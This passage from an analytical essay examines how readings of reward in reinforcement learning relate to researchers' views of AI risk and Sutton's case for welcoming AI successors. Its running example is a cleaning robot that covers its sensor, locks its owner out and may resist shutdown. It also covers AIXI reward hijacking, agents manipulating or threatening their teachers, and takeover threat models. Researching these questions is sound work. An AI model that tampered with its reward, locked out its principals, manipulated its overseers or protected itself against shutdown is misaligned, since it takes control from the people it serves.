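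### From having a goal to deserving to win

None of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession relies openly on his view of reward. It's still easy to see how someone could get from one to the other. If reward is an agent's own goal, then a machine that takes over the world may be succeeding at something of its own, and not just malfunctioning. A full argument might run as follows:

- An advanced AI agent has goals of its own.
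- Having goals gives the agent moral standing, or makes its success good.
- Human goals have no priority over the agent's.
- People therefore have no good reason to object if a more capable agent prevails.

Sutton doesn't put it this way and might not accept all of it. But he says that it is arrogant to assume human goals are best, and that it is wrong to treat AI systems as slaves.

Suppose the cleaning robot has covered its sensor and locked its owner out for good. It now gets a reward of 1 an hour and controls the house, so in a small way it has succeeded her.

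Reward defines the robot's task, but it is the robot's own goal only if the robot wants it. Experiments suggest that some trained systems, such as the late version of o3, do want reward in some situations, but the CoinRun agent pursued something else. A successor like the CoinRun agent could take over the world and still fail at the task its reward defines.

Even if the robot does want its reward, its success isn't good just because it is success. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". The robot's manufacturer could have made a sign error and given it a reward of 1 for every hour its sensor registers dirt. That robot would fill the house with rubbish, lock the door and get the same return as the robot with the covered sensor. If success at maximising reward is good in itself, both outcomes are equally good, and it doesn't matter which successor people build. But Sutton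 also says people should try to make the future good, so he needs some way to tell a good successor from a bad one.

The size of the robot's return doesn't measure how valuable its takeover would be. If the owner multiplied every reward by 1,000, the return from covering the sensor would rise from 9 to 9,000, but the robot would behave exactly as before and its takeover wouldn't be a thousand times more valuable. We also can't compare the robot's 9 with the 6 that she would get from clean floors and conclude that the world is better off by 3 when the robot wins, because the two numbers are on scales that were chosen separately.

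Sutton prefers a reward function with a component for understanding the environment better, and in choosing that component he is acting as a designer. A successor that spent its time understanding the universe would seem more worthwhile to many people than one that guarded a covered sensor, but they would be judging the reward by what they value.

Denying that human goals have priority doesn't help the case for succession either, because it doesn't give the robot's goals priority over the owner's. If their goals count equally, that is a reason to look for a compromise, such as giving the robot one room with a covered sensor and letting the owner have the rest of the house. Applied consistently, the agent-centric reading even supports resistance. In Sutton's view, people are agents too, and if each agent does well by achieving its own goals, then a person who wants to keep control of her house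 succeeds by breaking down the door. Byrnes observes that every agent's actions seem good from its own perspective, including those of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

Greater intelligence doesn't favor either reading. On McCarthy's definition, it makes an agent better at achieving its goals, whatever they are, so a more intelligent version of the robot would be harder to remove from the house.

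### Whether reward gives an agent interests

The claim about moral standing is harder to assess because it depends on what it takes to have desires and interests. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that reward is the essence of desire, while pleasure and motivation are only its normal effects. On his view, roughly, a creature desires something if representing it helps produce the signal the creature learns from. A machine with no feelings might meet this condition.

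On Schroeder's theory, a creature desires the thing it represents, not the signal. If a reading of "no dirt" represents a clean floor, the robot desires a clean floor. Covering the sensor then gives it false reports of a clean floor, so the policy with the highest return leaves its desire unsatisfied. If the reading represents nothing beyond itself, the robot desires the reading, and covering the sensor satisfies that desire. The reward function is identical in both cases, so we can't tell what the robot desires from its reward alone.

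Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, defends a more limited claim about agency. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, produces agents, because the systems it produces exploit the effects of their outputs on what happens next. Sutton relied on a similar difference when he denied that predicting text is a real goal. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin adds that a system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead may be acting for reasons. But an argument for moral standing needs more than this kind of agency, because a chess program can also search ahead, and few people think that beating it harms it.

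Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They argue that leading theories of the mind and of well-being together imply that some existing AI systems have well-being. They focus on language agents, programs that use a language model to make plans and that store goals and observations as text. If such a program really has desires, and getting what it desires is good for it, then its life can go well or badly. They also question the common assumption that well-being requires consciousness.

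Their argument is about desires in general and doesn't depend on reward. A language agent can have the goal of organising a party because a researcher wrote that goal into its memory. If they are right, an agent can have interests that didn't come from a reward signal. If interests require consciousness after all, a reward signal won't be enough, since a program can receive one without feeling anything. The agent-centric reading of reward therefore doesn't settle whether a successor would have interests, although reward would be relevant evidence if Schroeder's theory is true.

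If the robot does have interests, the owner has a reason to take them into account, and perhaps a duty not to switch it off carelessly, but she doesn't have to give it the house. A burglar has far more interests than the robot, and we are still entitled to stop him. Sutton's comparison with citizens supports the same conclusion, because a citizen who locks someone out of her own home has broken the law.

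Citizenship would also create a voting problem, made worse if digital minds are easy to copy, as Sutton expects. If each copy had an equal vote, a robot could win any election by making enough copies of itself. Someone who took the interests of machines very seriously might conclude that people should be slow to build machines with interests, at least until they know what they would owe those machines.

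### When a designer wants succession

On the designer-centric reading, succession that the designer didn't intend is a failure, however high the successor's return. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, takes this view in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He wants a mathematically defined problem with a guarantee that people will be happy with the result, no matter how well a machine solves it. Maximising a fixed objective doesn't provide that guarantee. In his example, a machine with the objective of preventing climate change does extremely well at it by eliminating the people who cause it.

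But the designer might have wanted that outcome. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Google co-founder Larry Page regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, on which Sutton has appeared, has a series about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. On the designer-centric reading, such a successor would count as a success if it took over as its designer planned, and so would Russell's machine if its designer had wanted to get rid of people.

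This reading doesn't explain why the designer's wishes should bind anybody else. Suppose Ana, one of the three housemates, buys a robot and programs it to take possession of the house because she thinks robots make better use of houses than people do. The robot locks out all three of them. Ana is delighted because she intended this. The robot is perfectly aligned with its designer, but that doesn't make up for Ben and Chloe losing their home.

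We could include Ben and Chloe among the people whose wishes define the intended objective, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do when they count everyone the agent's behaviour affects. Ana's robot would then be a failure. But we would first have to decide whether Ben and Chloe count, and how much, and we can't work that out from the idea that reward is a designer's instrument. Nor can we work out whether to count the robot. If it had interests, its designer could make it miserable and still get everything she wanted from it.

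Sutton's question about who sets the goals is strongest here. A government could build an AI system that obeyed it perfectly and use the system to take power from everyone else. The designer would have succeeded, and humans would still be in charge, but most of them would have no say. Someone who wants only to keep AI systems under their designers' control has no objection to this, but Sutton objects because he fears that central authorities will become authoritarian.

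His condition that change be voluntary would rule out both that government's plan and Ana's, because the people who lose power haven't agreed to lose it. It would also rule out a takeover by a machine pursuing its own reward.

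## Whether the reading explains who worries

Sutton, who calls reward the agent's own goal, tells people to welcome their AI successors. Russell, who judges a machine by whether people are happy with the result, wants a mathematical guarantee that they will be. This contrast might suggest that a researcher's reading of reward shapes their attitude to AI risk. Someone who thinks of reward as the agent's goal might see a machine that takes over as a new kind of success, while someone who thinks of reward as a designer's tool would see the same machine as a terrible mistake.

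That explanation fits those two men. It fits Sutton's co-authors less well, and it is weakest for a group of researchers who take the agent's goal even more literally than Sutton does.

### Sutton's co-authors

Andrew Barto wrote the textbook with Sutton, including its warnings to designers about badly chosen rewards, and worked with Singh and Lewis on the optimal reward problem. In March 2025, the computer science society ACM named Barto and Sutton winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing (ACM, 2025).

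Barto used the occasion to criticise AI companies for giving software to millions of people without safeguards. According to heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, he called this bad engineering and compared it to building a bridge and letting people use it. He didn't see AI companies limiting the harm their technology does, as engineers are supposed to. He also disliked the commercial motive for building huge data centres and charging for the software.

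These complaints are about products already on sale and don't mention machines seizing power. heise reports that Sutton joined Barto in warning about the pace of development and the race to release powerful but error-prone models. In the same year, Sutton claimed that certain organisations stoke fear of AI for their own benefit. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think companies sell unreliable products and still look forward to superintelligence. So "worried about AI" covers at least two attitudes, which may have different causes.

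David Silver is a closer comparison, because he co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, and both give the same account of reward. Yet Silver signed the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Byrnes is glad that Silver signed, but replies that such statements are easy to make and that the chapter with Sutton gives a different impression. The signature is weak evidence of how worried Silver is, but he and Sutton still seem to disagree more about risk than about reward.

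### An agent that maximises reward by definition

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical definition of the most intelligent possible agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. It weights each remaining program by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life, assuming that it will choose just as well at every later step. No real computer can run AIXI, but its definition is complete, so researchers can try to prove what such an agent would do.

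Reward defines AIXI's task and is also AIXI's goal, because AIXI plans by adding up the reward it predicts. It can't have learned a different goal in training, as the CoinRun agent did. Anyone who studies AIXI therefore soon has to ask what it would do to the channel that delivers its reward.

Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI discusses whether an advanced AI system might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, traces the concern to that book. In the 2012 article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. He lists questions about how the robot would behave in society and considers it "imperative" to investigate some of them before anyone tries the experiment.

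In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considers whether the robot would hack its own reward system, which he compares to taking drugs. He answers "likely no", because the robot would soon die and its total reward would be small. He also considers whether it would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and answers "likely yes".

The answer about drugs assumes that the robot could not look after itself once it had hacked its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already questioned this, as Hutter noted. The wiki article *Delusion Box* describes their argument, in which an agent uses a device to replace its own inputs with ones that signal the most reward, much as the cleaning robot covers its sensor. It adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. An agent that had taken control of its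 reward would also have a reason to protect itself, so it would not necessarily die soon.

AIXI makes this worse because, in its simplest form, it doesn't discount later rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot doesn't either, and will operate for 10,000 hours, a little over a year. Its test of whether reward depends on the floor or on the sensor reading takes two hours. If reward depends on the floor, the robot loses two hours of cleaning, or 1.2 units of reward. If reward depends on the sensor reading, it gains about 4,000 units. It should therefore run the test if it gives the sensor hypothesis a probability above about 0.0003. The test would be worth running even if the program for that hypothesis were 11 bits longer than the program for its rival, and so started with only 1/2,048 of the rival's weight.

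Michael Cohen's research starts from this problem. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which he co-wrote, draws on AIXI but concludes that people could not get AIXI to solve whatever task they liked, because it would eventually degenerate into "reward hijacking". His later paper with Hutter and Osborne extended the worry to advanced agents that learn their goal from what they observe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he also co-wrote, calls reward tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously.

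In 2024 Hutter gave a keynote on the safety of superintelligence, transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. He said that agents may tamper with their reward or their observations. A listener's note posted with the transcript reports that he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would do so, and conjectured that it would go on protecting itself and acquiring resources afterwards, a view far from "likely no".

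He also described possible remedies. An agent could defer risky decisions to a human mentor, or care only about reward within a short episode that ends when its operator opens the door. If all its rewards were negative, an agent could have a reason to shut itself down if it became too powerful.

The cleaning robot shows how this last idea works. When its owner subtracted 1 from every reward, cleaning returned −4 and covering returned −1, which didn't affect the robot's choice between them. Suppose the robot can also switch itself off for good, for a return of 0 from then on. Switching off is the worst option under the original rewards, where cleaning returns 6 and covering returns 9, but the best under the reduced ones. If only a superhuman robot could reach the switch, a less capable one would have to keep working. However, if being off gives the highest return, a robot that can't reach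 the switch might misbehave until somebody turns it off.

### The same researchers as designers

Several of the people who worked on AIXI also judge agents by what a designer wants. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the reward signal as a "goal proxy" that a capable agent might short-circuit. They suppose that a person, country or organisation designs an agent to satisfy its preferences. The designer's utility function, u*, scores everything that could happen, and the agent has its own utility function, u. Misalignment is the expected size of the gap between them:

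E|u* − u|

Everitt and Hutter first adjust both functions to have the same average and spread, so that their scales are comparable. If each function gives a score of 1 or −1 with equal probability, misalignment is 0 when the functions always agree and 2 when they always disagree. Everitt and Hutter conclude that greater intelligence is not a threat in a machine that tries only to help people achieve their own goals.

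*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the same distinction into a set of small test worlds. Each world gives the agent a reward, but researchers grade its behaviour by a separate performance function that the agent can't see. The tests include games in which an agent can exploit its reward and situations in which its supervisor is absent. The co-authors include Everitt and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), studies ideal agents like AIXI and ends with the implications of superintelligent machines.

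These researchers are the main counterexample to a simple link between the agent-centric reading and a lack of worry about AI. They worry because they assume that the agent wants its reward.

One could defend the link by saying they aren't truly agent-centric, because they measure success by the designer's wishes. But if only people who judge an agent by human wishes count as designer-centric, the link explains little, since such people would naturally worry about agents that might ignore those wishes.

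People can also worry without accepting the reward hypothesis. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Sutton, Silver and their co-authors, accepts that maximising a single reward without limit might produce intelligent behaviour, but calls it "inherently dangerous". In one of its examples, software agents that keep households comfortable and cut their costs might earn more reward by manipulating the market or submitting bluff bids, which people would not accept. The paper points to safer approaches, including agents that settle for a good enough result and agents that weigh several objectives, such as safety and ethics.

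### The cases side by side

The table compares what these researchers have written or said.

| Researcher | On reward | On risk | On succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | The agent's own goal, though designers can choose it badly | Thinks some people stoke fear of AI, but criticises the race to release error-prone models | Expects it and wants people to welcome it |
| Barto | The agent's goal, and a tool that a designer can tune | Criticises companies for releasing AI without safeguards | Did not raise it when he criticised the companies |
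| Silver | Enough to produce intelligence, but something users should help correct | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Does not discuss it in his chapter with Sutton |
| Russell | A fixed objective may leave out what people care about | Wants a guarantee that people will be happy with the result | Treats a machine that eliminates people to meet its objective as a failure |
| Hutter | What AIXI maximises by definition, and a proxy for the designer's goal | Expects a pure reward-maximiser to manipulate its teachers | Expects people to lose control, and leaves open which futures are desirable |
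| Legg, Leike and Everitt | A signal that can differ from the performance researchers want | Built tests for unsafe behaviour | Do not discuss it in their paper on those tests |
| Cohen | Something a capable agent will try to control | Expects a sufficiently advanced reward-maximiser to threaten human survival | Treats a machine takeover as a catastrophe |

Sutton is the only person in the table who recommends succession, so there is no one else to compare him with to see whether his reading of reward is the reason. The people who worked on AIXI are not independent cases. The encyclopedia article *Marcus Hutter* lists Legg and Leike among Hutter's doctoral students, and Everitt and Cohen have both written papers with him. They may share an attitude because they learned it from the same person or from each other.

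### Three other explanations

Sutton may worry less because he pictures a different kind of agent, one that is much smaller than its world and always partly wrong about it. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes his opinion that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient". He wants Oak Lab's agent to run on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

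Michael Littman, another veteran of reinforcement learning, has a similarly low opinion of current systems. In Scallan's *From teaching machines to teaching people* (2026), he says they need to see almost every possibility before they make reasonable decisions, and lack the creative leaps that animals make. He thinks a robot that can find its way around somebody's house is still a long way off. A researcher who spends years on such problems may find it hard to take seriously the idea of an agent that plots to protect its reward.

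Everitt and Hutter study ideal agents for the opposite reason. They argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason better, so they expect agents to approach the ideal as they become more intelligent. They admit that practical agents are rarely perfect reasoners, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions about neural networks from their results.

This difference separates Sutton from Hutter better than their views of reward do, since both describe agents that pursue reward. But the difference can't fully explain Sutton's attitude. He expects superintelligence, so he doesn't think agents will stay weak. An agent also doesn't have to be an ideal optimiser to lock its owner out. And Byrnes, who studies learning systems modelled on the human brain, is among the most worried.

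Politics may matter more than how someone reads reward. Sutton distrusts central authority and thinks humanity has run the world badly, so he has less reason to fear AI taking control. Hutter predicts something similar. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he writes that people may choose the goals of the first superintelligent systems, but "ultimately we will lose control". He expects those systems to build others, and the ones that seek resources to outcompete the rest. He thinks some of this would happen whatever goals the first systems had.

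But Hutter doesn't recommend this future. He expects a world that is neither heaven nor hell, in which an individual life is worth less because minds are easy to copy. He writes that what is desirable is subjective, and he only suggests candidates for a universal value, such as diversity or the survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe. He also raises the possibility that peaceful cooperation would require a powerful world government and severe limits on freedom, which is close to what Sutton fears most. Sutton and Hutter make much the same forecast, and their theories of reward don't explain why Sutton welcomes it while Hutter withholds judgement.

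Hutter's more recent concerns are also political. According to a critical review of his 2026 book, *Job-Less Utopia*, he argues that machines will take nearly all jobs and that taxes on their output could support everyone. He then asks whether democracy would survive once the state no longer needed its citizens' labour, but the reviewer thinks he has no good answer. This danger to democracy would arise even if every machine did exactly what its designer wanted. Barto's complaint about commercial motives is also about people's conduct, and someone could share it on either reading of reward.

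The kind of system people work on could also shape their attitude. Someone who trains agents by trial and error sees many mistakes and fixes most of them, so the next mistake may seem fixable too. A theorist who studies a perfect reward-maximiser sees an agent that will exploit any fault and has no reason to wait for a repair. Sutton's career has given him experience of correcting agents, and Oak Lab gives him a stake in their safety.

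Silver has worked on both sides. He helped build AlphaZero, and in 2011 he co-wrote a paper with Hutter and others on a practical approximation of AIXI. Hutter reports that the program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given their rules. This background might help explain why Silver takes extinction more seriously than Sutton does, but nothing he has written with Hutter or Sutton confirms it.

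Where people work explains less about who worries, because DeepMind employed both people who made reinforcement learning more powerful and people who studied how it could go wrong. Silver built game-playing agents there, and Legg, Leike and Everitt wrote their safety tests there. Hutter's homepage also lists him as a DeepMind researcher. Researchers who are already worried may also be more likely to choose work on safety.

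### How to tell the explanations apart

The order in which a person's views appeared would help show whether the reading led to the worry. Hutter had already discussed the manipulation of human teachers in his 2005 book on AIXI. In the 2024 keynote, he said the work on AIXI spanned the previous 25 years and the safety work the last 10 to 15. We would expect this order if taking the agent's goal literally had led him to worry.

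Cohen, by contrast, may have worried about the risks of AI first and then chosen AIXI as a way to study them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on those risks.

Sutton had stated the reward hypothesis by 2004, almost two decades before his Shanghai talk on succession. So his view of reward could have shaped his view of succession, but the dates prove little, because many other things could have influenced him in between. But if someone welcomed succession before forming any view about reward, their view about reward can't have been the original cause.

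People who changed their minds would be more informative. Turner finished his doctorate believing that trained agents pursue reward, and later rejected the idea. If a person's reading of reward affects how much they worry about risk, his worry should have changed too, unless he also found new reasons to worry then.

A survey could compare many more people, but no published survey appears to cover both how researchers read reward and how much they worry about AI. Such a survey would also have to cover the rival explanations. Suppose 400 researchers respond, half with an agent-centric reading and half with a designer-centric one. Some expect future agents to remain limited learners, and others expect them to be nearly ideal optimisers.

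| | Expect limited learners | Expect near-ideal optimisers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-centric | 30 of 150 worried (20%) | 35 of 50 worried (70%) | 65 of 200 worried (32.5%) |
| Designer-centric | 10 of 50 worried (20%) | 105 of 150 worried (70%) | 115 of 200 worried (57.5%) |

In this example, among researchers who expect the same kind of agent, the level of worry is the same under both readings of reward. A survey covering only reward and worry would still show a large gap between the readings, 57.5% against 32.5%, but only because more of the agent-centric researchers expect limited learners.

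The survey would also have to ask separately whether reward defines the agent's task, whether the agent wants reward, and whether reward is good for the agent. Cohen might agree that a capable agent wants reward and worry for that reason, while someone who thought reward was good for the agent might find a takeover easier to accept. If the survey counted both answers as agent-centric, the two effects could cancel out.

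An experiment could test more directly whether the reading causes the attitude. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same facts about the cleaning robot, but describe it to one group as an agent pursuing its own goal and to the other as a tool with a faulty instruction. They could then ask both groups how dangerous a more capable version would be. Random assignment would make the groups alike, on average, in their politics and in the systems they build. But a difference in their answers would show only the effect of a short description, which may be much weaker than the effect of a view someone has held for twenty years.
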